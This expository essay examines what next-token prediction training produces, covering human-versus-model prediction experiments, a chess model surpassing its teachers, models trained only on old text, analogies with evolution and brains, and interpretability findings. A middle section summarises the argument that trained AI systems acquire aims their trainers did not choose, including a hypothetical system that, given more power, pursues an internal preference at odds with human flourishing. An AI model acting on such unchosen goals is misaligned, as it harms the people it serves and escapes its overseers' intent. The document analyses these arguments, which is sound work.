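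Another participant in the discussion of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* took Yudkowsky to mean only that the task leaves room to improve beyond human ability, like chess or calculating the digits of π, and Yudkowsky confirmed this. A later reviewer complained that the title describes the trained systems, while the post argues only about their training task. The reviewer added that the task's difference from human tasks, rather than its greater difficulty, is what matters for showing that networks think differently from people.

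This dispute involves four separate claims:

- Training continues to reward better prediction beyond human ability.
- Training actually produces abilities beyond human level.
- People can bring out those abilities by prompting the network.
- The resulting thinking is unlike human thinking.

Yudkowsky's cases are good evidence that the reward for better prediction continues past human ability. The loss can keep falling until it reaches the entropy of the text, and that limit doesn't depend on how clever the writers were.

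But the remaining reward may be very small. Few web pages list products before their factors, and predicting an experiment's outcome or the culprit in a detective novel lowers the loss on only a few tokens. Most papers also state the main result in the abstract, so it is already in the predictor's context before the results section begins. Training may therefore produce much less ability than perfect prediction would require.

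We also can't infer how a network will think from the difficulty of the task. People often explain in writing how they solve problems, and copying their methods may be the easiest way for a small network to lower its loss. The critic suspected that GPT-4 had learned some of its methods because they were useful for prediction and others because they were already implicit in the text.

### People against language models

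In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) tested people on the task that base models train on. They showed 60 people random passages from a collection of web pages, one token at a time. The participants guessed each next token and then saw the correct answer. They were right on 29% of their 18,530 guesses.

GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same data. Even GPT-Neo-125M, a base model with only 125 million weights, did better than every participant. Practice didn't seem to help much, since the seven people who made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

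Part of the gap came from the way the models divide text into tokens, which is unfamiliar to people. When the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words, people came considerably closer to the models. That filter also removed many rare names, which models may predict better than people do, so it isn't clear how much of the change came from tokenization.

Guessing the most likely token isn't quite what models are trained to do, so Shlegeris and colleagues ran a second experiment to estimate people's prediction loss. Nobody can quickly assign probabilities to 50,000 tokens, but people can compare two of them. Suppose only "tea", "coffee" and "water" could come next, and someone thinks "coffee" is half as likely as "tea" and "water" a quarter as likely. The probabilities must add up to 1, so that person gives "tea" a probability of

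1 / (1 + 1/2 + 1/4) = 57%

Very unlikely tokens add little to this sum, so the researchers didn't need to compare the real next token with the whole vocabulary. They used GPT-2 small to generate plausible alternatives, then corrected for how often it would generate each one. The 54 participants judged how likely one token was compared with another by choosing from 11 levels between 1% and 99%.

People's estimated loss was higher than GPT-2 small's. This estimate is rough because it came from only 120 passages and assumed that all participants would assign the same probabilities. Some participants also found the scoring system confusing, and people who predict text well may still be bad at putting numbers on their uncertainty. Shlegeris and colleagues think that some people could match the smaller models with enough practice, but that even the best would probably predict worse than much larger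 ones.

In one sense, these results support Yudkowsky's claim that being human is not enough to do a language model's task. But people write much more coherently than GPT-2, so predicting text better than humans doesn't imply being more capable in general. A writer needs only one good continuation, while a predictor has to estimate the probabilities of all the plausible ones. Those probabilities depend on many details that hardly affect the quality of writing, such as how often different surnames appear.

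Breadth also helps language models. The critic in Yudkowsky's discussion compared GPT-4 to a shop's recommendation system, which serves a hundred million customers better than any person could. A person who studied one customer closely might still serve that customer better.

### A chess model that outplayed its teachers

Chess allows a more direct comparison between a predictor and the people it learned from. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained Transformers with 50 million weights only to predict the next character in records of online games. Each network learned from games by players rated no higher than one of three limits: 1000, 1300 or 1500. The records included the moves and results but not the ratings. The researchers then estimated each network's rating from 300 games against the chess program Stockfish.

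The network trained on players rated up to 1000 and the one trained on players rated up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. By the usual rating formula, a player rated 1500 should score about 95% against one rated 1000. However, the networks surpassed the players they learned from only when the researchers used a low sampling temperature. At a temperature of 1, the software draws each token with its predicted probability, while near 0 it almost always picks the most probable token.

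Choosing the most probable move helps when different players make different mistakes. Suppose every player finds the best move in a position 40% of the time and otherwise picks one of six bad moves with equal probability. An accurate predictor gives the best move a probability of 40% and each bad move 10%, so always choosing the most probable move would produce the best move every time.

Players can also have different strengths. Suppose each of three players always finds the best move in a different third of positions and chooses randomly among ten moves in the rest. Each player plays the best move 40% of the time. In every position, the predictor gives the best move a 40% probability and each of the other nine moves less than 7%, so its most probable move is always the best one. Zhang and colleagues compare this to taking a majority vote.

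Voting doesn't remove errors that most players share. If 60% of players fall for the same trap, a predictor that always picks the most probable move will make that mistake every time, so it will do worse than the average player in that position.

In real games, the network trained on players rated up to 1000 chose Stockfish's top move 23% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 30% of the time near 0. The lower temperature raised its estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points per move on average. In some positions the gain was above five points, and Zhang and colleagues think these gains explain much of the improvement. A weak player can play reasonably well until one serious blunder, and different players tend to blunder in different ways.

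The third network did not surpass the 1500-rated players it learned from. Zhang and colleagues suggest that stronger players make more similar choices, leaving fewer scattered errors to cancel out. Higher-rated groups' moves did vary less in common positions. But both successful networks levelled off near 1500, so the limit may instead be how well a network of this size can play.

The experiment shows that prediction training can produce a system that plays better than anyone it learned from. It doesn't show that the system found ideas unavailable to human players, and Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors is not evidence of new abstract reasoning.

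### Why a good predictor can still write badly

At a temperature of 1, even a perfect predictor of these chess players could not outplay the best of them. Zhang and colleagues prove this for any group of k people who are all equally likely to supply the answer in every situation. The predictor's output is an average over the group, so its expected score is the average of theirs:

R(predictor) = (1/k) · Σ R(person i) ≤ R(best person)

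Here R is the expected score. The proof doesn't cover cases in which different people write in different contexts. If doctors answer medical questions and plumbers answer plumbing questions, a perfect predictor will answer each kind about as well as the relevant expert, and better overall than anyone who knows only one of the two fields. But it still won't give better medical answers than the doctors do.

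The same reasoning applies to writing quality. Suppose 5% of essays with a certain opening are excellent. A perfect predictor sampled at a temperature of 1 will continue that opening with an excellent essay 5% of the time, even if it represents the difference between good and bad essays very accurately. Improving a model's predictions makes its writing more like that of the people who would have written the text, so its writing gets better only if it was previously worse than theirs.

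A prompt can change which people a predictor imitates. If 5% of essays are excellent, and a certain magazine's name is ten times as likely to appear above an excellent essay as above any other, adding that name to the prompt raises the chance of an excellent essay from 5% to 34%. This is how attributing answers to "Professor Smith" made GPT-3 more truthful. Karvonen's chess network likewise played much better after random opening moves when he edited its internal estimate of the players' skill, so it was already capable of better moves than it had been making.

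Prompting is less useful when no human has written the kind of text someone wants. A web page headed "The complete cure for the common cold" is far more likely to contain quackery than a working cure. Even if a predictor represented enough biology to design a cure, it should still give quackery a high probability, because that is what usually follows such a heading. For the same reason, asking it to write like a superhuman scientist could produce an imitation of science fiction.

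Abilities beyond human level should be easiest to bring out when human text records an outcome that its writer did not have to predict. If a network could factor large numbers, someone could type a product in the format of Yudkowsky's list and read the factors from the continuation. If it could predict experimental results, a researcher could give it the methods section of a new study and look at the probabilities it assigned to different findings. Human text doesn't offer a similar format for getting the network to write an essay better than any person could.

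Developers can also use reinforcement learning to make rare good answers common, but a good answer after this training doesn't prove that the pure predictor already had the ability.

### Models trained only on old text

Cancelling human errors is different from discovering something no human knows, and it is difficult to test ordinary language models for discovery because their training text usually contains the answer. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested whether a post-trained OpenAI model could choose which of two theories was a genuine reinterpretation of the evidence. The historical cases included Einstein's relativity and Lorentz's earlier aether theory. The model was right 87% of the time when it saw the real names and 48% of the time when they were disguised, while guessing would score 50%. Even with the names disguised, it always got relativity right, apparently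 because it recognised the formula.

Researchers can also try to remove a discovery from a trained model and see whether the model finds it again. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) did this with well-known computer science algorithms, and the models failed to recover nearly half of them. The removal was imperfect, so some of the successes may have come from leftover knowledge.

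Training a new network only on text from before a certain date avoids most of this problem. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a base model with 13 billion weights on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They measured its loss on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. The loss rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

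*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar rise for TypewriterLM, a model with 7 billion weights trained on text from 1700 to 1913. These results show that the models have less information about later events, but they don't show how well the models can forecast. A better test of forecasting would compare the loss on real events with the loss on equally plausible events that never happened.

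Levine and colleagues also tested whether models trained on pre-1931 text could write programs in Python, a language created decades later. They put example programs in the prompt and gave the models 100 attempts at each problem. The models solved a few problems, with larger ones doing better, but did far worse than models with the same architecture trained on modern web text. Every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to an example. In the most interesting success, the model received a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and it wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. This suggests it could apply the idea of reversing an operation in a new setting, though the prompt supplied almost all the program.

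The AI researcher Demis Hassabis has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Existing models trained only on old text are so weak that we would learn little about prediction in general if they failed. On a test of easy school science questions, TypewriterLM scored 43% and talkie 56%, compared with 77% for a much smaller modern base model. Scanned text from old books also contains many errors. Levine and colleagues found that text from standard scanning software was only 30% as useful for training as the same text transcribed by people.

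A success could also be misleading, because later information can get into the training text through misdated documents or modern introductions to old books. Despite the filtering, talkie learned some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations.

*GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes a model that was trained on pre-1900 text, then trained with reinforcement learning to reason about observations that nineteenth-century physics could not explain, such as the photoelectric effect. Because of this extra training, its answers can't show what it would have worked out from prediction alone. The prompts also supplied the puzzling observations, which were a large part of the original discoveries.

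Asking a model trained only on older text about the future may not reveal its best forecast. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks...* reports that talkie's answers expressed doubt that there would be a second world war and described 2026 as a world of steamships, railways and penny novels. The conversational version of talkie had post-training, partly guided by a modern model. But a pure predictor should also answer as a writer in 1930 would have, even if it had learned enough about the world to make a better forecast.

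A predictor that does produce new truths will probably produce falsehoods as well. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, extend the earlier proof about unseen facts, such as birthdays. That proof assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which leaves almost no room for discovery. They add a set of candidates that the training data makes plausible without settling whether they are true. If the candidates a model produces have an average probability γ of being true, then

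true candidates / false candidates = γ / (1 − γ)

The model produces one falsehood of this kind per discovery when γ is 50%, and nine when γ is 10%.

The number of discoveries a model makes depends on how much total probability it assigns to statements it has not seen. For a well-calibrated model, that probability is roughly the share of training statements that appear only once. If this share is 20% and no unseen statement has more than a 30% chance of being true, discoveries can make up at most about 6% of the model's output.

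Uzunoglu and colleagues tested the theory by training existing models further on data about materials and DNA and varying how many facts appeared only once. Models that saw more of these facts correctly produced more chemical formulas and DNA changes from data published after their original training ended. Because of this extra training on materials and DNA, the experiment doesn't measure what a model would discover after predicting ordinary text. The theory also gives no way to tell which of a model's plausible suggestions are true, so someone would still have to test them.

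## What do comparisons with evolution, brains and other trained networks show?

Existing next-token predictors are too weak to show what much better prediction would produce, so people also argue from other products of optimisation: animals shaped by natural selection, brains shaped by experience, and other networks trained by gradient descent. Each resembles prediction training only in part, and how much the differences matter depends on the conclusion someone draws.

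### Evolution and the word "just"

Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves in later generations. Selection produced people, yet someone doing long division is thinking about arithmetic, not offspring. In his 2026 essay for Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander adds that the person isn't even reasoning that correct answers lead to good grades, a good job, money, survival and then children. By the same logic, a network trained to predict tokens need not do a sum by recalling which tokens tend to follow the digit 3.

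Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, make the same point by calling people "just next-child producers", a parody meant to expose the assumption that a simple training objective must produce a simple system. They argue that anyone who dismisses language models because of their objective has to explain why the same reasoning doesn't apply to people.

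The comparison relies on John Tooby and Leda Cosmides's 1992 argument, from evolutionary psychology, that organisms carry out adaptations rather than try to maximise their fitness. An adaptation is a trait that spread because it helped ancestors reproduce. A taste for sweet things spread because sweet foods were usually nourishing, but it also makes people enjoy diet drinks with no calories. Alexander's example is a monk who swears an oath of celibacy even though selection shaped his brain for reproduction.

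The comparison with evolution is a good reply to the claim that a next-token predictor can't think because of its objective. That claim is general, so one counterexample refutes it, despite the many differences between evolution and gradient descent. But the counterexample shows only that a simple objective can produce complex thought. Selection for reproduction has also shaped bacteria for over three billion years without making them capable of mathematics. People also chose this example knowing how it turned out, and only a species capable of complex thought could cite itself as evidence. Forecasting that a text predictor will acquire a particular ability still requires showing that the ability lowers the loss on human text and that gradient descent can find it.

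Hussain and colleagues don't claim to have shown that language models think. They acknowledge that our ancestors' environment may have been richer than online text, and that competition for resources may have favoured intermediate goals that encouraged cognition. They suggest that prediction could lead to similar goals in a different way, because human writers had motives, and a network predicts their writing better if it models those motives.

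Johannes von Oswald and colleagues (2023) found that small Transformers trained to predict artificial number sequences ran their own optimisation procedure within a forward pass. The procedure fitted a simple rule to the numbers so far in the sequence. This shows that prediction training can produce an optimiser inside a network, but fitting a rule to numbers is very different from having a human motive.

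### Evolution as a warning

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use the same fact about evolution in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to argue that AI systems will acquire aims their trainers didn't choose. Natural selection could act only on how many descendants people left. It gave them desires that usually led to descendants in the conditions their ancestors lived in. Conditions have since changed, and people still have those desires but often avoid having children, for example by using contraception.

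According to this argument, trainers are in a similar position because they can act only on what a system does. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* gives the example of an AI system trained on people's approval of its outputs. The system might acquire an internal preference that led to approval during training. With more power, it might satisfy that preference better through something as different from human flourishing as the artificial sweetener sucralose is from sugar.

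*Humans aren't fitness maximizers* uses a thought experiment to show how little people value genetic fitness for its own sake. The question is whether you would agree to be killed and replaced by an entity that used your atoms to spread your genes as effectively as possible. Someone who cared only about genetic fitness would gladly agree.

Few people deny that training for a result can fail to create a desire for that result. The dispute is about how often this happens and how large the gap will be between what a system is trained for and what it wants. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue about the evolution argument, one character objects that people train networks for very specific tasks all the time. Human evolution is only one case, so it can't show how often training fails in this way. The warning that AI training will fail like this is a forecast, so it depends on how closely evolution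 resembles gradient descent, much more than the reply to "just a next-token predictor" does.

The argument implies that training a pure predictor for low prediction loss need not make it desire low prediction loss. The argument doesn't show whether the predictor would have any desires.

### Pope's objection

Quintin Pope's 2022 essay *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (artificial general intelligence) argues that natural selection and gradient descent act on different things. Selection changes the genome, which influences how a brain learns and what it finds rewarding. A person's values then develop through a lifetime of learning. Gradient descent directly changes the weights, which store what the network has learned.

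Pope set out the comparison in more detail in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023).

| Role | In a person | In a network |
|---|---|---|
| Sets up the learning process | Genome | Training code |
| Stores what the system has learned | Connections between neurons | Weights |
| Applies it to the current situation | Neural activity | Internal activity |

On this view, ancestral and modern humans are separate training runs. Their brains learned in different surroundings, much as the Amber and Crystal language models learned from different mixtures of prose and code. Comparing the two groups of humans shows how surroundings affect what a brain learns, but the warning is about what one trained system would do when its situation changed, and the comparison doesn't show that.

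Pope also argues that evolution had almost no chance of making people value genetic fitness. Selection can act only on traits that vary, and no ancestral human could have valued genetic fitness more than another did, because none of them had the concept. An AI system trained on human text, by contrast, will probably have some concept of human values during training.

Pope gives other reasons to prefer evidence from human learning. Billions of people have learned values, while the human species evolved only once, and researchers can observe and experiment on learning today. But these people aren't independent cases, since their genomes and brains are very similar. For questions about how a system's values relate to its training, Pope gave about 60% of the weight to human learning, 4% to evolution and 36% to everything else. He later moved much of this weight to current results in machine learning.

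His objection is convincing against treating human evolution as a preview of AI training. But changing a network's weights directly doesn't amount to choosing how it thinks, because the loss doesn't determine which computation produces the output. In *Why does gradient descent matter?*, Yudkowsky and Soares similarly describe the result of training as a mostly working answer that the optimiser happened to find, rather than one an engineer chose.

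### Culture and sudden gains

Some people expect AI abilities to jump suddenly because human abilities grew so much in a short part of evolutionary history. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, attributes that growth to culture. Most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies, whereas people pass on some of their knowledge.

He assumes that a brain updates itself twice a second, which gives about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation. Natural selection makes one update in that time. If only one ten-thousandth of what people learn survives in culture, and each brain update is worth as much as one evolutionary update, culture still accumulates information about 100,000 times as fast as evolution does.

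Pope concludes that human abilities jumped because culture removed an enormous waste of learning. AI developers have no similar waste to remove, since they put most of their computation into one large network and keep its weights. Pope still thinks AI could improve very quickly for other reasons, such as AI systems doing AI research.

The contrast with animals is less sharp than this suggests, because some birds learn songs from older birds and some chimpanzees learn tool use from other chimpanzees. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects to Pope's further claim that forecasts of AI progress shouldn't refer to evolution at all if we understand this jump and its cause is absent from AI. That standard, applied consistently, would rule out most arguments from past cases.

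Pope's account suggests an important difference between a text predictor and an early human. The predictor trains on the written part of accumulated culture, so it can learn the results of thousands of years of mathematics without having to discover them, as long as they help it predict the text.

### The genome as a bottleneck

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that gradient descent sets a network's parameters directly. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of their book's online supplement, they argue that this makes human-like values less likely.

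The human genome has about 3 billion DNA bases. Each base is one of four kinds, so it can hold two bits, which makes about 750 megabytes in total, and much of that is repetitive. This is too little space for natural selection to have stored instructions for every social situation. Our ancestors benefited from looking like good friends, and genes that made people genuinely friendly were a simple way to achieve this.

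Llama 3.1 405B, one of Meta's language models, has 405 billion weights. At 16 bits each, they take up about 810 gigabytes, over 1,000 times as much as the human genome. A network that size can store a huge number of conversational patterns, so it may be able to predict friendly behaviour without being friendly. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to predicting what a drunk person will say, which doesn't require getting drunk.

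However, storage space only sets an upper limit, and a network with room for many separate patterns may still learn a few general ones. *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* points out that gradient descent strongly favours simple functions. Experiments on small predictors give some support to both possibilities. Othello-GPT seemed to work out the state of the board with many local rules, but Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues' network represented five hidden sources in about 10 dimensions, though it had room for far more.

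### Which biological process does training resemble?

Alexander says his comparison between evolution and next-token prediction is slightly off, but easier to explain than a more accurate one. He thinks it would be more accurate to compare evolution to the companies that design AI systems, and next-token prediction to the way a brain learns during its lifetime. This is close to Pope's version.

Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, matches gradient descent to evolution instead, and learning from a prompt to learning during a lifetime. He points out that under certain assumptions, the expected change in a trait under natural selection follows the gradient of fitness. In a standard model from genetics, the change in a trait's average over one generation is

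Δz = V · s

V is the heritable variation in the trait, and s is the proportional increase in offspring for each extra unit of the trait. If V is 4 and each extra unit brings 1% more offspring, the average rises by 0.04 per generation. Like gradient descent, selection takes a small step in the direction that currently helps. But gradient descent computes the slope for every weight, while selection follows it only roughly, through which organisms happen to survive and reproduce.

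In *eLife*, Midler and Vazquez (2026) treat evolution as setting the starting condition of a network that then learns. They contrast this with genetic algorithms, which repeatedly copy the best-performing networks and randomly change the copies' weights. A genetic algorithm used this way has no stage corresponding to learning within a lifetime.

| Source | Evolution corresponds to | Lifetime learning corresponds to |
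|---|---|---|
| Alexander | Companies designing AI systems | Next-token training |
| Pope | Setting up the training code | Training the weights |
| Buckman | Gradient descent | Learning from the prompt |
| Midler and Vazquez | Setting a network's starting condition | Training from that starting condition |

None of these comparisons fits a language model exactly. Its weights contain facts that a person has to learn, such as who was president in 1880. They also contain the ability to learn a new pattern from a prompt, and people get the corresponding ability largely from their genome. Prediction training is therefore partly like evolution and partly like a lifetime's learning.

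*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* suggests comparing training to breeding animals for a chosen trait. The comparison suits post-training better than pure prediction, because someone who trains an assistant can look at its behaviour and decide what to reward, as a breeder does. In next-token training, people choose the text, and the text determines the loss at every position.

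### Predictive coding

Alexander thinks lifetime learning is a close match because brains may also learn largely by prediction. The best-known theory of this kind is predictive coding, which holds that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects itself when the input differs. In Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard's influential 1999 version, higher areas of the visual system send predictions to lower areas, which send back only the difference between the prediction and the input.

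Their model offered an explanation for why certain cells in the visual cortex respond strongly to a short line but weakly when the line extends further in both directions. If these cells signal prediction errors, they should respond weakly to a long line, because its middle is easy to predict from the rest.

The errors can also drive learning. In a simple version, the strength w of a connection changes by

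Δw = η · (actual − predicted) · x

Here x is the activity passing through the connection, and η sets the size of the step. A correct prediction leaves the connection unchanged. Next-token training corrects the scores of tokens in much the same way, as in the earlier "tea" example.

Deeper in the network, the processes differ more. Gradient descent works backwards from the error through every layer, while in predictive coding theories each connection usually adjusts using signals available at that connection. James Whittington and Rafal Bogacz showed in 2017 that a predictive coding network can approximate the backward calculation under certain conditions. Their result makes the comparison more plausible, but doesn't show that brains learn this way.

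Alexander gives the example of a teacher who says "three plus three is", where a child who has learned addition can predict the next word. He admits that this oversimplifies. It leaves out that the child also answers aloud, asks questions, counts objects and cares about the teacher's approval. A text predictor's guesses during training don't affect what it reads next.

*My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* argues that the resemblance between AI and brains suggests few learning processes work well. Both learn a model of their environment mainly through prediction and use a smaller amount of reinforcement learning to direct it, even though most AI researchers weren't trying to copy the brain. But the comparison fits assistants better than pure predictors, which are trained without reinforcement learning.

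Pope also points out that brains get very good at predicting what they will see, yet people don't sit in dark rooms to make the view more predictable. This example is like the monk's celibacy, but it involves learning during a lifetime instead of evolution. A process can shape a mind by rewarding accurate prediction without making that mind value prediction.

### Matching language models to brain recordings

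Neuroscientists have compared language models with brains more directly. They record brain activity in people reading or listening to a text, run the same text through a model, and save the model's internal activity. They then fit a linear formula that predicts the brain recordings from the model's activity, and test it on recordings left out of the fit.

Martin Schrimpf and colleagues (2021) compared 43 language models, including base models such as GPT-2, with recordings of human brain activity. The best models accounted for nearly all the explainable variation in one set of brain scans. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to match the brain better, but the researchers found no such relationship for the other language tasks they tested. They took this as evidence that predictive processing shapes how the brain understands language.

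The qualification "explainable" is important because brain scans are noisy. If noise limited even an ideal model's predictions to a correlation of 0.3 with the recordings, a model that reached 0.3 would get a perfect score while accounting for only 9% of the total variation.

Ariel Goldstein and colleagues (2022) recorded from electrodes on the brains of nine patients listening to a 30-minute podcast. The patients' brain activity contained information about a word before they heard it, and also varied with the probability GPT-2 gave each word. This suggests that listeners continually predict upcoming words. But neighbouring words are related, so the brain's response to one word will contain some information about the next even if the listener isn't predicting anything.

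In *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* (2024), Richard Antonello and Alexander Huth argue that language models match brain recordings because the models capture many features of language, not because brains share the objective of predicting the next word. They compared many representations of language and found that the ability to predict future words was neither the only nor the best explanation for how well a representation matched the brain. Within a language model, the representations best at predicting future words matched the brain less well than some others.

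Prediction may still be a good way to discover these features under their explanation. A network's middle layers might represent grammar and meaning because the later layers need them to predict the next word. But many other tasks require the same features. Features useful for translating English into German would probably match brain activity too, but that wouldn't show that people translate English into German as they listen.

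Research on vision supports this reading. In 2014, Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that networks trained to recognise objects could be used to predict activity in monkeys' visual cortex, and that networks better at recognising objects generally gave better predictions. The networks were not trained to predict what the monkey would see next, so systems with different objectives can evidently learn features that match the same brain.

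Some of the match between language models and brains may come from even simpler features. Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues (2024) reanalysed three widely used sets of brain recordings. Earlier studies had often fitted their formulas to some moments in a recording and tested them on neighbouring ones. Brain signals change slowly, so neighbouring moments look alike whatever the person is hearing. In tests of this kind, a feature that recorded only closeness in time scored higher than the language models. When the researchers kept the test moments apart from those used for fitting, sentence length, sentence position and the meanings of individual words explained most of GPT-2's remaining success on one dataset.

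Hussain and colleagues cite the brain studies as a precedent for text prediction making a network more human-like. The match suggests that base models learn some of the same distinctions that affect people's brains. It's much weaker evidence that the models process language the way brains do, because a linear formula can pick out a few useful features from thousands of numbers and ignore the rest.

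### A sentiment unit and a line-break circuit

Trained networks are the closest comparison for a future predictor, and researchers can test and edit them. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* says that broad analogies like the one with evolution might have been reasonable in 2005, but that researchers now have much more direct evidence about how trained systems behave.

One of the best early examples is a unit in Alec Radford and colleagues' 2017 network that tracked whether a review was positive or negative. The researchers found it when they trained a simple classifier on the network's internal activity and saw that the classifier relied heavily on that unit. On a separate set of film reviews, a classifier using all the units was only 0.6 percentage points more accurate than one using that unit alone.

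The result shows that a network trained to predict characters can learn to represent a property of the whole review that nobody had labelled. This property was especially useful for prediction because almost every product review in the training text expresses an attitude, which affects many of its words. Most facts about a writer are harder to infer and affect fewer words, so there's no reason to expect a single clear unit for each of them.

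*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), by Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, shows in more detail how a network makes a prediction. It traces the circuit that predicts line breaks. Many documents have a maximum line width, so a line ends when the next word won't fit. If the limit is 40 characters, the line already has 36, and the next word is "kitchen", the network should predict a line break. To do so, it has to infer the width from earlier lines, count the characters in the current one, and estimate the length of the next word. The network receives tokens, not letters, so it also has to learn how many characters each token contains.

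This ability would reduce loss a lot. In text with 60-character lines, about one token in 13 is a line break. A predictor that used only this frequency would lose about 0.39 bits per token to uncertainty about whether the line was about to end, and one that always predicted this correctly with certainty would lose none. On such pages, even a partial improvement could reduce loss more than verb agreement, which reduced it by 0.05 bits per token in the earlier invented figures.

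Gurnee and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, which places counts along a curve that twists through about six dimensions of its internal activity. Alexander explains why this method is unusual. A network could use a separate dimension for each possible count, but 100 counts would then take 100 dimensions. It could also put all the counts on one straight line, but it would then have trouble telling neighbouring counts apart.

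The model represents the line's maximum width similarly. Some of its attention heads, the parts that bring in information from earlier tokens, rotate one curve relative to the other so that the two curves line up near the end of the line. The model then compares the remaining space with the length of the likely next word. When the researchers edited the internal count, the model's predictions of line breaks changed accordingly.

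Alexander uses this example to show that even when the task is to predict one token, the mechanism can be very different from a table of which tokens usually follow which. He compares the curves to doughnut-shaped patterns of activity in brain cells that track location. Both may be efficient ways of using noisy parts to represent a quantity, so the resemblance doesn't show that brains and language models learned them for the same reason.

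Claude 3.5 Haiku is a post-trained model, and the study didn't compare it with its base model to test whether this circuit came from prediction training. Most of it probably did, since the circuit improves predictions on every line of fixed-width text. The circuit shows that the network can count and compare, but its calculation is too small to show that the network can carry out a long chain of reasoning.

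### Steinhardt's weights

Soon after publishing his essay on thought experiments in January 2022, Steinhardt listed how much weight he would give to different "anchors", his term for sources of evidence about future machine learning systems. The percentages below are shares of the total weight.

| Anchor | Weight | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Current machine learning | 4 | 37% |
| Complex systems | 3 | 28% |
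| Thought experiments | 2 | 19% |
| Evolution | 0.5 | 5% |
| The economy | 0.4 | 4% |
| Humans | 0.3 | 3% |
| Corporations | 0.2 | 2% |
| Biological systems | 0.2 | 2% |
| Non-human animals | 0.1 | 1% |

Steinhardt borrowed the idea of combining anchors from successful forecasters, who usually average several points of view. He gave the top three much more weight because each covers a broad class of cases, while evolution and humans are single examples. He gave animals even less weight because they are hard to study and he expected future systems to be more capable than people.

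Steinhardt gave current machine learning twice the weight of thought experiments, such as the perfectly optimising system described earlier. He thought the reverse ratio was also defensible, but objected to five to one in either direction. Important developments often can't be foreseen from current systems, and thought experiments can sometimes help anticipate them. If he couldn't strongly rule out a hypothesis from one of his top three anchors after an hour's thought, he gave it at least a 30% chance of eventually gaining support from the other two.

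Steinhardt's share for evolution is close to Pope's 4%, but he gave humans only 3%, while Pope gave human learning 60%. Part of the difference is that Pope was asking how training shapes a system's values, whereas Steinhardt was asking about future systems in general. One reader told Steinhardt that such a general list might be counterproductive, because AI systems will probably resemble humans in some respects and not in others. Steinhardt agreed that specific questions are better, but thought the list would reveal hidden disagreements.

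## Would a pure predictor plan, or have goals of its own?

To predict the text of a novel about a burglary, a network may need to work out that the burglar will deal with the alarm before she opens the safe. It then represents her plan, but it can do this without making plans or having goals of its own. People who argue about whether predictors plan or have goals often have different abilities in mind, and evidence for one can be weak evidence for another.

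| Ability | What the network does | In the burglary novel |
|---|---|---|
| Representing someone's plan | Infers what a writer or character intends | Expects the burglar to deal with the alarm |
| Computing ahead | Prepares information at one token for use at later ones | Stores which door the alarm protects, for use a page later |
| Playing a character with goals | Produces text in which someone pursues an aim | Writes the burglar's own account, with each step leading to the safe |
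| Having a persistent goal | Favours the same outcome whatever the text is about | Pushes the novel, a recipe and a tax form towards one result |

The evidence that base models infer a reviewer's attitude or a chess player's skill bears mainly on representing other people's plans.

### Why predicting people might require planning

Steinhardt argues that predictors will learn most of what planning requires because so much human text involves planning. People write with a plan in mind, if only for how to finish the sentence, and someone who is teaching or persuading plans for effects beyond the text. Histories, novels and news reports also describe people who plan. A network that can simulate this planning should predict all of this text better. Steinhardt expects next-token predictors to plan less than systems trained by reinforcement learning, but to acquire most of the same machinery and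 act as if they can plan.

Steinhardt gives the example of a program that returns a running total, which has to create a variable for the total before the loop that adds to it. Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, often creates such a variable and calls it "sum". Steinhardt thinks Codex plausibly plans ahead from the structure of the whole program. But it could also have learned that programs with this kind of description usually begin with that line, which would produce the same output.

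The argument makes it likely that some planning lowers prediction loss, but it is weaker evidence about how far ahead a network will plan. We should expect short-range planning first, because looking a few words ahead helps in a large share of sentences, while working out how a chapter will end helps with few tokens.

Steinhardt also distinguishes the ability to plan from what he calls optimisation, which is choosing from a wide range of actions based on their long-term consequences. He accepts that prediction training gives a network only a short-term target, the correct next token. But he worries that later training or a suitable prompt could lead the network to use its planning ability for longer-term goals.

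### How training rewards computing ahead

Training can lead a network to compute things that help only with later tokens, even though it scores each token separately. Later positions can use the intermediate results of earlier ones, so the computation at one position affects the losses at many others.

Write ℓᵢ for the loss on the prediction made at position i. When training software works out how to adjust the computation at that position, it adds up the effects on

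ℓᵢ + ℓᵢ₊₁ + ℓᵢ₊₂ + … , up to the end of the passage

Suppose storing a fact at position 10 takes up capacity and raises the loss there by 0.1 bits, but lowers the loss at position 30 by 0.5 bits. Training will then favour storing it.

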